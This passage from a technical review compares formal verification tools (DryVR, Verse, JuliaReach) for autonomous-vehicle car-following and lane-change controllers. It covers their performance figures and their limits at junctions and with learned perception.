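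DryVR also restricts the model in ways that matter for MOHA. Its mode changes depend on time intervals, not on the gap or the speed. The starting point must fully determine the motion within a mode, so a leader that varies its braking freely has to be represented as a series of modes with different braking rates. The graph has no loops, which limits each check to a bounded time, although Fan and colleagues give a condition under which safety for one pass through the graph implies safety for any number of repetitions. Within these limits, DryVR took a few minutes per scenario to verify automatic emergency braking, merging and overtaking or to find counterexamples.

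### Several vehicles

Every additional vehicle multiplies the number of modes. Four cars with three modes each have 81 combinations, and ten have 59,049. Verse avoids listing them all by following the reachable set forwards and creating a combination only when the vehicles can get into it. The user writes each vehicle's decisions as a short Python program and supplies a map and a description of the sensors' output. Verse computes reachable sets with DryVR or another interchangeable method, so a proof obtained with DryVR depends on the same sampled bounds.

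The largest scenario that Li and colleagues report has seven cars on a road with five parallel lanes. The check took 90 seconds on a laptop and went through 37 combinations of modes. They also compared Verse with JuliaReach on a line of cars in which each car brakes if any car ahead is within 18 m. The smallest true distance between consecutive cars is between 11.5 and 12.9 m.

| Cars | Combinations of modes Verse visited | Verse (seconds) | JuliaReach (seconds) | Distance Verse proved (m) | Distance JuliaReach proved (m) |
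|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 | 77.5 | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 | 243 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 | 447 | 4.3 | 12.0 |

Verse is much faster, but the distance it can prove shrinks by about 3.4 m with each car because the uncertainty about when one car brakes passes to the car behind. If that continued, Verse would prove only 0.8 m for five cars, less than the 1 m that the safety property requires, and would raise a false alarm. JuliaReach tracks how the variables depend on each other and loses almost no distance as cars are added.

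Verse cannot express MOHA's car following in the natural way, with each car as a separate agent. In Verse, a vehicle's flow may depend only on its own state, and other vehicles can affect it only when it changes mode. But Helly's law uses the leader's position and speed at every instant. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, with a platoon controller as their example. Verse can handle several vehicles, maps and uncertain sensors, but it gives up the continuous interaction between vehicles that defines car following.

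### Lane changes, junctions and current practice

MOHA controls acceleration only, and Lin leaves steering to future work. To handle cars that cut in, another chapter of his thesis uses a learned automaton to estimate the probability that a neighbouring car will change lanes. A controller then responds to a weighted average of the current leader and the possible new one. Lin reports that this improved safety in simulation, but he did not verify it formally. A safety proof could not rely on the weights, because it would have to cover even unlikely cut-ins.

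Verse can check simple lane changes. In one scenario, a car must move to the next lane when it gets within 3 to 5 m of a slower car. The full automaton for two cars has 11,025 modes and 122,580 switches, but Verse needed only five of the modes and finished in under six seconds, while JuliaReach took four minutes. In another scenario, three cars kept a safe distance on straight lanes. When Li and colleagues changed the map to curved lanes, Verse reported a possible violation after one car merged left. The decision program was the same on both maps, so a proof for one road does not carry over to another.

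Junctions remain a larger gap. Verse can import road maps in a standard format, but its reported car scenarios take place on parallel lanes and a race track, with no crossing traffic or right-of-way rules. Roohi and colleagues' benchmark includes sideways distances between cars, but only on a straight road. At a junction, a checker would have to consider many combinations of routes, and a rule such as "give way if any car is approaching" is hard to express in most tools. The states in which at least one car is approaching do not form a single set with flat faces, so the engineer has to write a separate switch for each car.

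Most developers of learned controllers have chosen expressiveness. Manganaris and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that learned robot controllers are typically deep neural networks, and they list autonomous vehicles among the applications such methods are making viable. They attribute this success largely to scale, since methods that improve with more data and computing power tend to beat those that depend on human knowledge. A model built on three hand-chosen inputs and a law from 1959 depends on human knowledge. But Manganaris and colleagues also point out that the complexity behind the success of learned controllers limits confidence in them.

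Verse's treatment of sensors shows how far checking is from covering such systems. The user can specify that a sensor misjudges another car's position by up to half a metre, and the proof then covers every error within that range. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this simple range does not capture the errors of a learned vision system, which depend on the situation, the light and the weather. They plan to add "perception contracts", which would state the conditions under which a vision network's errors stay small enough for the car to remain stable.
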